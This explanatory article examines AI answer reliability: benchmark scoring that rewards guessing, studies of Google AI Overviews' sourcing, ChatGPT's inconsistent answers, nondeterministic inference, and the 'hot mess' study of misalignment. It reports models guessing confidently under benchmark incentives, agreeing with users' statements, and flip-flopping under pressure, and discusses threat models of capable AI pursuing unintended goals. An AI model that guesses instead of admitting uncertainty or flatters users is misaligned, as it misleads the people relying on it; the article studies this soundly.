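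Two invented systems show why a high rate can go with high accuracy. Each answers the same 100 questions.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong | 12 | 14 |
| Declined | 8 | 56 |
| Hallucination rate | 12/20 = 60% | 14/70 = 20% |
| Precision | 87% | 68% |
| Net score | 68 | 16 |

System C has three times the hallucination rate of System D, yet it gives fewer wrong answers and a much larger share of its answers are right. Its rate is high because it fails on only 20 questions and guesses on most of them. The rate can even rise when a system improves. If System C learned the right answers to five of the questions it now declines, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but out of 15 failures instead of 20, so its rate would rise from 60% to 80%.

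The rate is still useful for estimating how likely a system is to give a false answer when it can't produce the right one. Someone who asks System C about an obscure drug interaction has reason to worry about that 60%, especially if the question is harder than most on the test.

Real models have also combined high accuracy with a high hallucination rate. On the earlier version of the quiz, Artificial Analysis recorded the highest accuracy, 57%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but its net score was only 20. That implies wrong answers to 37% of all questions and a hallucination rate of about 86%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score 57 − 3 × 37 = −54, far below the 0 it would get for answering nothing. The same calculation gives about 43 for Fable 5.2 on the newer version.

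Published hallucination rates from different testers can't be compared directly. OpenAI first reported a rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and changed it to 2% about three hours later. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) documents the change from archived copies. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. The gap is so large that the two testers almost certainly used different questions and denominators.

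### Is scoring really the cause?

Arithmetic is enough to show that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it is harder to show that this reward is what makes chatbots guess. In their experiments, Kalai and colleagues changed the instructions and scoring for models that were already trained. A more direct test would have been to train one copy of a model with a penalty for wrong answers and another without.

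Some of the paper's results also suggest that incentives are only part of the problem. If models guessed only because they expected no penalty, stating one should have stopped them. It reduced guessing, but all four models still answered far too often at penalties of 3 and 9. They may have overestimated their chance of being right, or training may never have taught them to act on such instructions. The paper treats the negative scores as evidence of overconfidence, which open rubrics make visible. The continued guessing is compatible with the paper's account, since a model that has always trained for exams without penalties has had little practice at anything else, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

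OpenAI's recent models give the account some support. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. So a model can guess much less without getting fewer answers right. Incentives had also changed a little by then. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on the quiz a weight of 10% in the firm's overall ranking of models, and a low hallucination rate 5%. If a hypothetical model gets half the questions right and declines the rest, extra guesses raise its score on average only when each is more likely to be right than wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. This doesn't show that the ranking caused the improvements, but developers now have a prominent score that a model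 can raise by declining to answer.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that special tests for hallucination are enough, because a good result on one can't make up for lower scores on many other tests. They therefore want penalties in the main benchmarks, including tests of programming. Artificial Analysis takes a different view of programming. It holds that models should never invent factual information, but that an attempt that might fail is useful when the task is to write new code.

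Other researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter article that accompanies the research, replies that a model can always abstain when it is uncertain, and adds that this doesn't require a large model. The quiz results support the second point, since a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. But a system can easily avoid falsehoods by declining to answer nearly every question, and the article doesn't show that a system can avoid them while answering as many questions as people want.

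The paper acknowledges that its proposal is artificial in some ways. Users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that avoids guessing when the prompt states a penalty for errors may still guess in ordinary use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined also leaves no category for "I would guess 1932, but check", which is often the most helpful reply. And a long answer, such as a biography, can contain one false statement or twenty, but the theory counts it as an error either way.

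Kalai and colleagues accept that web search reduces hallucination. A more optimistic view is that better models with search will nearly always find the answer, so they will rarely guess. But some questions have no answer that anyone could look up, such as the birthday of a person who has never published it. When a search finds nothing reliable, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still gives a guess a higher expected score than "I don't know".

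## Google's AI Overviews: correct answers that their sources do not support

Many people use an answering system without choosing to, because Google Search has placed AI-written answers above its ordinary links since 2024. Google calls them AI Overviews, and in July 2025 it reported more than 2 billion users. A customized version of Gemini writes the answers, and Google says it works with the company's ranking systems and database of facts. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the system runs several related searches for each question. The model then writes an answer from the pages it finds and links to them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports a median of eight links per Overview.

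In April 2026, the New York Times published Oumi's test of these answers. Oumi, a start-up that builds AI tools, put 4,326 questions to Google Search in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the answers to the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

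Multiplying these figures shows what happened to the Overviews as a whole:

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Wrong answers became rarer, but so did correct answers that the linked sources fully supported. Some news reports left out the second result. Popular Science's *Study* reported that nine out of ten Overviews were "correct and reputably sourced", but according to Oumi, 39% were both correct and fully supported.

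### What counted as correct

The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. Wei and colleagues had human annotators write questions with a single answer that would not change, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The annotators looked at four answers from OpenAI models and kept a question only if at least one was wrong. A second annotator then answered it independently, and the question stayed in only if the two annotators' answers matched.

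After a third annotator answered 1,000 of the test's questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the test was still wrong or ambiguous. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question that expects one year has two right answers.

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told the Times that the study had "serious holes", partly because of such errors. If Overviews gave a defensible answer to every faulty question and the grader marked all those answers wrong, the faults would account for about 3 of the 9 percentage points of error in February. They are less likely to explain the improvement since October, because the questions were the same both times.

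Google prefers *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the test, cut to 1,000 questions. It leaves out near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded) and questions on which sources disagreed. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the similar scores come partly from making the test harder again. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1 on the original test, 58.4 after the cleaning, and 55.6 after Haas and colleagues dropped questions that all the leading models had answered correctly. Dropping them made the test harder for models that work from memory. A system that can search might find the remaining questions easy and gain more from the corrected answers. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores when models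 have search tools, so they recommend the test only for models without search. It therefore isn't an obvious replacement for SimpleQA here either.

### What counted as supported

Oumi also used AI for the grading. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each Overview with the reference answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the linked passages supported each statement. People checked some of the results by hand. On 25 accurate Overviews, HallOumi++ made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The sample is small, and Oumi sells the technology behind HallOumi++. But the company ran the same experiment in both rounds, so a constant grading error would not by itself produce a rise from 37% to 56%.

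An Overview counted as fully supported only if its sources supported every claim in it, including claims that nobody had asked about. An Overview could give the right year, link to a page that confirmed the year, and still fail because of an unsupported remark in the next sentence. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported.

The standard for accuracy was looser because it covered only the answer to the question. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an Overview that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a former baseball pitcher, but the wrong date of death. Such an answer counts as correct if the question asks only for his age at death.

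Oumi also checked claims against only the passages that the links pointed to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page could count as unsupported. It left out Overviews whose links did not point to passages it could find. Oumi could not see exactly what text Google had given the model.

Xu and colleagues did use the full text of the pages, and found much better support. They sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split these into about 98,000 claims and compared them with the cited pages, with these results:

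| Relation of the cited pages to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| They support it, at least in general terms | 89.0% |
| They do not mention it | 7.0% |
| They contradict it | 2.7% |
| They disagree with one another | 1.4% |

Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%, because the program did not read links to social media. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the 11% figure, because the pages had often changed by the time the program fetched them.

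Even so, only 41.9% of Overviews had support for every claim. Overviews averaged about 13 claims, and if each of 13 claims independently had an 89% chance of support, all 13 would be supported only about 22% of the time (0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22). The measured share is higher, partly because some Overviews are short and probably also because unsupported claims cluster in certain Overviews.

The difference between 67% and 89% of claims is hard to interpret because Oumi used obscure questions and short passages, while Xu and colleagues used popular queries and whole pages, and a different model judged each study. Xu and colleagues also did not test whether the claims were true, so their study does not update the 91% figure.

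### Why support can fall as accuracy rises

An Overview can draw on the pages given to the model and on what the model learned in training. Suppose the pages describe a bridge but don't mention the year it opened. A model that retained few facts from training may get the year wrong or leave it out, while one that retained more may supply the right year. Accuracy then goes up, but the system still links to the same pages, and none of them confirm the year.

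Google's own tests fit this explanation. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored two generations of Gemini on several kinds of factual task:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 63.2% | 76.4% |
| Answering with a search tool | 63.9% | 83.8% |
| Keeping a long answer within a supplied document | 74.2% | 69.0% |

The margins of error are about 2 points, so the drop in the last row is probably real. The comparison makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because these are not the exact models behind the Overviews. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that Google Search was probably running a less capable version of Gemini 3 at the time.

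Length could also have played a part. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an Overview with five claims passes the strict test 77% of the time and one with ten claims passes 60% of the time. A model that wrote longer Overviews would therefore score as less grounded, even if each claim was as likely to be supported as before.

The newly correct answers, a net 6% of the questions, can't explain the change by themselves, because the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell by about 14 percentage points. Many questions that received a correct, fully supported answer in October must have received a less well supported or wrong one in February.

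### Wrong answers with good and bad links

One of the questions was when Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum. The Overview's answer was 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986, and a Jamaican newspaper reported the opening the next day. According to The Star, one of the Overview's three links led to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella, with photographs but no opening date. Another led to a travel blog that was vague about the date, and the third to a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who opened all three would have had good reason to doubt the answer, but would have had to look elsewhere to find the right date.

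In another case, the search found the right page but the model misreported it. Asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview stated that there was no record of his induction. It linked to the organization's website, where a reader who clicked through could find him in the list of 165 members.

An answer can also be false when its source supports it. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first among competing technology journalists. A day later, Google also ranked him first and cited his win. Google responded that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't really make.

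Links help only the readers who follow them, and Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

The Times article also contained an estimate that many other outlets turned into a headline: Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation starts from Google's figure of more than 5 trillion searches a year, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) traces to internal company data from January 2025. A year has 8,760 hours, so

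5 trillion ÷ 8,760 ≈ 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 9% ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

TechSpot arrived at 57 million by rounding the error rate up to one in ten.

This multiplication assumes that every search produces an Overview, which is far from true. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed that half of them do and got 616 million errors a day, or about 26 million an hour. Xu and colleagues saw an Overview on just 13.7% of their queries, which would lower the total to about 7 million an hour. That percentage may not hold for Google as a whole, because they used only trending queries, about half of which concerned sports. Overviews also appeared far more often for queries phrased as questions (64.7%) than for the rest (9.5%).

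The 9% error rate is just as uncertain because, as Google objected, people don't usually search for the winners of obscure engineering awards. The next table shows how much the result depends on both numbers. Its error rates of 3% and 1% are invented for comparison.

| Searches that show an Overview | 9% wrong | 3% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million an hour | 17 million | 5.7 million |
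| 50% | 26 million | 8.6 million | 2.9 million |
| 13.7% | 7.0 million | 2.3 million | 0.8 million |

Ordinary questions are probably easier, since SimpleQA left out every question that the OpenAI models answered correctly all four times. But it also left out questions about recent events and anything else that might change, and search systems can get those wrong too. In late 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the Overview, there were no credible reports that he had. A newspaper headline about his death appeared directly below it. "Tens of millions" is therefore possible but poorly supported, while a figure in the millions would need much less generous assumptions.

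An hourly total also can't show whether people would be better informed without Overviews. The Decoder points out that the study made no comparison with ordinary search results, which contain mistakes of their own. Xu and colleagues offer a partial comparison, using website credibility ratings from 0 to 1. The sites that Overviews cited averaged about 0.73, compared with 0.62 for all first-page links. But the top three links averaged 0.75, so people who usually click one of those would find slightly more credible sites than the Overview cites.

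## ChatGPT asked the same questions ten times

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT the same 719 questions ten times each. Mesut Cicek, a marketing researcher at Washington State University, led the study. Each question was a hypothesis from a marketing or management article published since 2021, and ChatGPT had to say whether it was true or false. An answer counted as right if it matched the article's finding.

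The researchers ran the experiment in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5 and repeated it in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes both as free versions, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The percentages are therefore dated, but asking each question ten times separates two faults that a single accuracy figure combines: a steady lean towards "true" and inconsistent answers to the same question.

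| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy on hypotheses the articles did not support | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Hypotheses with ten right answers | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses with ten wrong answers | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with a mixture | 19.8% | 13.2% |

### Correcting for chance

Tossing a coin gets about half of all true-or-false questions right. Cicek and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far ChatGPT got from 50% towards a perfect score. For 2025 the result is

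(0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60

For 2024 it is 0.53. (The university's account gives 60% for both years, which fits only the second.)

Coin-flipping is a weak baseline here, though, because the articles supported most of their hypotheses. In 2025, ChatGPT was right 80% of the time overall but on only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. Even if it got every supported hypothesis right, those figures imply that at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported. Answering "true" every time would therefore score at least 76%. ChatGPT beat that score by about 4 points at most, and may have done worse.

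The paper calls its correction Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement. In its usual form, kappa replaces the 50% with the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each answer comes up. If 76% of the hypotheses had support, ChatGPT must have answered "true" about 96% of the time. Chance agreement would then be 0.76 × 0.96 + 0.24 × 0.04, or about 0.74, and kappa would be

(0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

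If more than 76% of the hypotheses had support, kappa would be even lower. So 0.60 greatly overstates how well ChatGPT told good hypotheses from bad ones.

### A steady lean and changing answers

In 2025, ChatGPT's answers changed between repetitions on 13.2% of the hypotheses. About 54% of its answers on those hypotheses were right, which is little better than guessing. Cicek recalls several cases with five answers of "true" and five of "false". The university reports that ChatGPT judged only 73% of the hypotheses correctly every time and presents this as inconsistency, but about half of the other 27% got the same wrong answer all ten times.

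Steady errors, where all ten answers were wrong, accounted for roughly 70% of all wrong answers in 2025. Repeating the question could not have removed them, and taking the majority of ten answers would have raised accuracy from 80% to 82% at best. The share of hypotheses with ten wrong answers stayed at 13.9% from 2024 to 2025, so the whole net gain of 3.5 points came from hypotheses on which the answers varied.

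Cicek and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's lean toward "true" to a predisposition to confirm whatever statement the user supplies. Post-training can produce that kind of agreement, as ChatGPT's April 2025 update showed. The data also fit another explanation. ChatGPT had to choose between "true" and "false", with no credit for abstaining. If most published hypotheses hold up and a system can't tell which ones fail, "true" is the best guess every time.

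ChatGPT averaged 9.3 right answers out of ten when the hypothesis said that one thing affects another by way of a third, but only 7.4 when it said that the size of an effect depends on something else. The paper takes this as evidence of weak conditional reasoning. ChatGPT's lean toward answering "true" could also explain the gap, if the articles confirmed more hypotheses of the first type. And a study that finds no support for a hypothesis hasn't shown it to be false, a limitation that the paper partly acknowledges.

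Newer models differ widely in how consistent their answers are from run to run. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models predict people's survey answers ten times from the same profiles. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both survey items, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

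### Why identical prompts get different answers

Most of the variation in a chatbot's answers is probably deliberate. The model draws each token at random, so if it gives "true" a 90% chance, it will return ten identical answers only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If it gives "true" a 99% chance, it will do so about 90% of the time. A reasoning model also draws the tokens of its written reasoning at random, and an early difference there can lead to a different conclusion.

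Setting the temperature to zero stops these random draws, but many recent models don't offer the setting. An OpenAI error message that a developer posted in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* shows that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. According to the software company Braintrust, GPT-5.1 and later models accept other values only when reasoning is off. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

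Even at temperature zero, a model's answers can vary because rounding changes with the number of requests a server processes together. Thinking Machines tested this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but the texts diverged further after that.

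The model may also change. A company can update it without notice, and a product that combines several models can send the same question to different ones. Outsiders have trouble detecting either. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* retested Claude Opus 5 about a day after the first tests, and one score fell by more than the spread of three earlier runs. The data were not enough to tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether three runs had understated its normal variation.

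Earlier turns in a conversation can affect a chatbot's answer because they are part of its input. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept repeating the same false statement, for example that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the statement, and some models switched back and forth. Cicek and colleagues don't report whether each of their ten repetitions started a new chat, but they found no steady rise or fall in accuracy from the first prompt to the tenth, which suggests that any effect of earlier turns was small.

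| Source of variation | Does temperature zero remove it? | What else removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes | Fixing the random numbers |
| Rounding in batches of varying size | No | Arithmetic in a fixed order |
| Model updates and routing | No | Running a fixed copy of one model |
| Earlier conversation | No | A new chat, with stored memories off |

These causes are hard to tell apart in a finished product. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, using 200 questions that call for a list. They did not log in, so stored memories and earlier chats could not affect the answers. Two answers to the same question on the same service named a different first item 32% of the time. Many of the questions had several good answers, so the 32% is not an error rate. Web search adds variation,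 but ChatGPT's lists often differed even when two runs used the same search query and cited the same sites. The researchers could not determine how much of the variation came from search, from the model or from routing.

### Making answers repeatable

Engineers have made the most progress on rounding. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant arithmetic so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 Feynman texts then came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. Processing each request alone would also work, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42* that this severely cuts the number of requests a server can handle. Within two weeks of Thinking Machines' announcement, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025)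 announced a version of the fixed-order method for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

Later work found gaps in these fixes. A server may also split a long prompt into pieces, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request, and both can change the rounding. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another such program. Most configurations gave identical results throughout with one small model, Llama 3.1-8B, but every configuration failed some comparisons of every kind with another, Gemma3-4B. The test compared every bit of the raw scores behind the token probabilities, so it counted many differences that would never change a word. Vosti, the researchers' own program, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and computer-checked proofs cover its scheduling and main calculations.

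The slowdown from making answers repeatable has also shrunk. Existing repeatable modes fix one conservative method for each calculation. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. In its tests, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing modes. These tools help people who run their own models, but a ChatGPT user can't choose the software on OpenAI's servers.

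A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Suppose it gives "true" a 60% chance for a hypothesis that is in fact false. If it draws its answers at random with those odds, about four in ten are right, and someone who asks twice has a 48% chance of getting two different answers, a sign that the model is unsure. At temperature zero with fixed rounding, it answers "true" every time, so it is always wrong on that hypothesis and asking again doesn't reveal the uncertainty. If the hypothesis were true, the same settings would make the model always right, so repeatability improves accuracy only when the right answer was already the more likely one.

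### Changing the words

A reworded question is a different input, so even a perfectly repeatable system may answer it differently. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a test in which models had to pick the top 20 genes from the same table. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning could produce very different lists, even when each prompt gave almost the same list every time it was repeated.

To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to subtract the variation that would occur anyway. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did so in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, which tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on medical questions. They asked about each treatment in a positive form ("Does X work for Y?") and a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"), and supplied the same summaries of clinical trials both times. They then used another model to classify each answer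 by the direction of the evidence it reported.

When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the two answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When they asked one positive and one negative question, agreement fell to 72.0%. Changing the wording lowered agreement by about 4 points, but nearly 24% of pairs disagreed even when the wording stayed the same. Researchers who compared the two forms without repeating either would have attributed all 28 points of disagreement to the wording. The gap was wider in four-turn conversations where the user kept pushing in one direction. Agreement was 78.4% for repeated positive conversations and 70.7% for opposed ones.

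Asking about each hypothesis in opposite wordings could also help explain ChatGPT's lean in the hypothesis study. Cicek and colleagues used only one wording for each, so their results can't distinguish a tendency to treat published hypotheses as right from a tendency to answer yes to anything. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models each question both ways. In one example, a person wants to sue a retail chain and asks how to file the claim. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is a wrong alternative. The model answered yes to "Is this a courts question?" and also to "This is not a courts question, correct?" It also answered yes to both forms for "consumer", so it got two of the four questions right, whereas the first question alone would have given it a perfect score.

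## Measuring how much of a model's error is random

In the hypothesis study, ChatGPT had only two possible answers, so counting the hypotheses with ten wrong answers was enough to show that most of its errors were steady. Counting works less well when a question has four options, because a model can pick the same wrong option every time, spread its mistakes over all three wrong options, or do something in between. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses an old formula from statistics to measure where a model falls between these extremes.

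The study came out of a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic in the summer of 2025 and was motivated by concern about how very capable future AI systems might fail. Such a system might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended, or its behavior might be a "hot mess" that serves no goal at all, and these dangers call for different precautions. But much of the data comes from ordinary multiple-choice questions, so the results are also relevant to systems that only answer questions.

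### Bias and variance on two questions

The formula splits a model's average error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. For a multiple-choice question with four options, each answer becomes four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the model answers B and the correct option is A, its answer is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of one answer, known as the Brier score, is the sum of its squared differences from the target, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 + 1 = 2 for a wrong one. Bias² is the squared distance between the target and the model's average answer, and variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and that average.

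Suppose a model answers a chemistry question and a history question ten times each. A is correct for both, and the model chooses it four times on each. In chemistry, its six mistakes are three Bs and three Cs. In history, all six are B. Its average answer in chemistry is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0), so

bias² = (1 − 0.4)² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54

Six wrong answers out of ten, at 2 points each, make an average error of 1.2. The variance is the rest, 1.2 − 0.54 = 0.66, and error-incoherence is 0.66 / 1.2 = 0.55. The same steps give the figures for history:

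| | Chemistry | History |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | A 4, B 3, C 3 | A 4, B 6 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Bias² | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Variance | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Most common answer | A (right) | B (wrong) |

The model is equally accurate on both questions, but the most common of its ten answers is right for the chemistry question and wrong for the history question.

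Error-incoherence can be high on a question even when all of a model's mistakes are the same. In that case, it equals the model's accuracy on that question, as in the history column (0.40 and 40%). A model that correctly chose A nine times and wrongly chose B once would score 0.90. So a value near 1 on a single question may only mean that mistakes are rare.

For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance on all the questions and divide it by the total error, which gives more weight to the questions that a model often gets wrong. Most of their charts use a penalty based on logarithms instead of squared differences, but the results look similar. They use "variance" to mean how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question again, whereas most statistics textbooks use it to mean how much the results change when the same kind of model is trained again.

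### Thirty answers to every question

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All date from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. The models answered GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge cut down to 5,700 questions. Other tasks covered programming and attitudes relevant to AI safety, such as a model's stated reaction to being disconnected.

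Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers collected three answers with each of ten sets of example questions placed before the real one. The measured variation therefore comes from both the random choice of tokens and the change of examples. To check whether 30 answers were enough, the researchers collected 100 per question from o3-mini on GPQA. The totals for the whole test stabilized at around 30 answers per question, but the figures for single questions may need more.

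For the main results on the three commercial models, the prompt asked for a probability for each option instead of a single letter, which lets a model express doubt. A model that can't decide between A and B can write 0.5 for both every time, and its error then counts as bias with no variance. If it has to choose a letter, it may pick A half the time and B the other half, and half of its error is then variance. The same pattern appeared when the prompt asked for a single letter.

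### Scatter grows with the length of the reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average before answering, divided them into equal groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning for every model family they tested on GPQA. Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same level of error-incoherence, and it rose at nearly the same rate, although the larger models got more questions right.

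The trend was similar on safety questions, with some noise. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched almost every attempt between two opposite answers about being disconnected. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. In the programming tests, where a model had to fix faults in real software, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took.

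Difficulty alone could produce the pattern, because models tend to write more on hard questions and were less accurate when their reasoning was long. A commenter in the later dispute over the paper called the result obvious, arguing that everyone makes more slips on harder tasks and that there is no reason to expect errors from a consistently wrong aim to increase at the same rate.

A second comparison partly addresses this problem by holding the question fixed. For each GPQA question, the researchers split a model's answers at the median reasoning length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, while accuracy was about the same in both. The programming tests gave the same result when split by number of actions. For someone using a chatbot, this suggests that an unusually slow answer is about as likely to be right as a quick answer to the same question, but less likely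 to be repeated. Asking again should therefore reveal more after a slow answer than after a quick one.

Deliberately giving a model more room to reason, through a setting often called a reasoning budget, had a different effect. Raising the budget improved accuracy. It also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every commercial model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think that larger budgets may help a model go back and correct itself, but companies don't publish how the settings work. As a sign of self-correction, the researchers counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, and found no clear connection with error-incoherence on GPQA. On MMLU, more frequent use of the word went with higher error-incoherence, if anything.

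### Larger models and the hot mess theory

Size had a less consistent effect. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, treating longer reasoning as a sign of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, the share of error that came from scatter fell with size. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy.

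Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as its answers become less varied. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4 on hard questions, and a large one has 0.3 for both. The large model's answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is 0.5 rather than 0.4 because bias fell faster than variance. The Qwen3 results on hard questions followed this pattern. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also tended to rise with size in Gemma3, another family of open models, but not in Llama3.

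A toy experiment gave a clearer trend. The researchers trained very small networks, of at most 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The networks always chose the most likely token, so their variance came from starting at different points rather than from random sampling.

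The idea behind the experiments comes from a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, by Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. He proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be. He doubted that a superintelligent AI would pursue a goal with great consistency, partly because humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet and constantly undermine their own plans. Arguments that such an AI would be catastrophic if it had the wrong goal usually assume this consistency.

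To test this, he asked scientists he knew to list 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and machine-learning models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

The essay presents the survey as a pilot, and it is weak evidence. Respondents' rankings by coherence differed widely, so they may have understood the word differently. People may also judge something incoherent because they can't follow its plan. The essay suggests that crows could be as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because observers understand fewer of their actions. Something could also become less coherent and still get better at achieving its goals, if its abilities grew fast enough. The 2026 paper repeats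 the survey alongside its experiments, but the survey still only records the opinions of eleven people.

### Averaging answers and voting on them

Averaging E independent answers from the same model divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging ten answers to the chemistry question would cut its variance from 0.66 to 0.066 and leave its bias² at 0.54. Error-incoherence would drop from 0.55 to 0.11, even though the average answer would still give the correct option only 40%.

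Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and combining them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and bias did not change. They note that the method is often impractical for a system that acts, because many actions can't be undone and tried again. A system that only answers doesn't have this problem, since asking it for the boiling point of ethanol 32 times takes time and money but changes nothing in the world.

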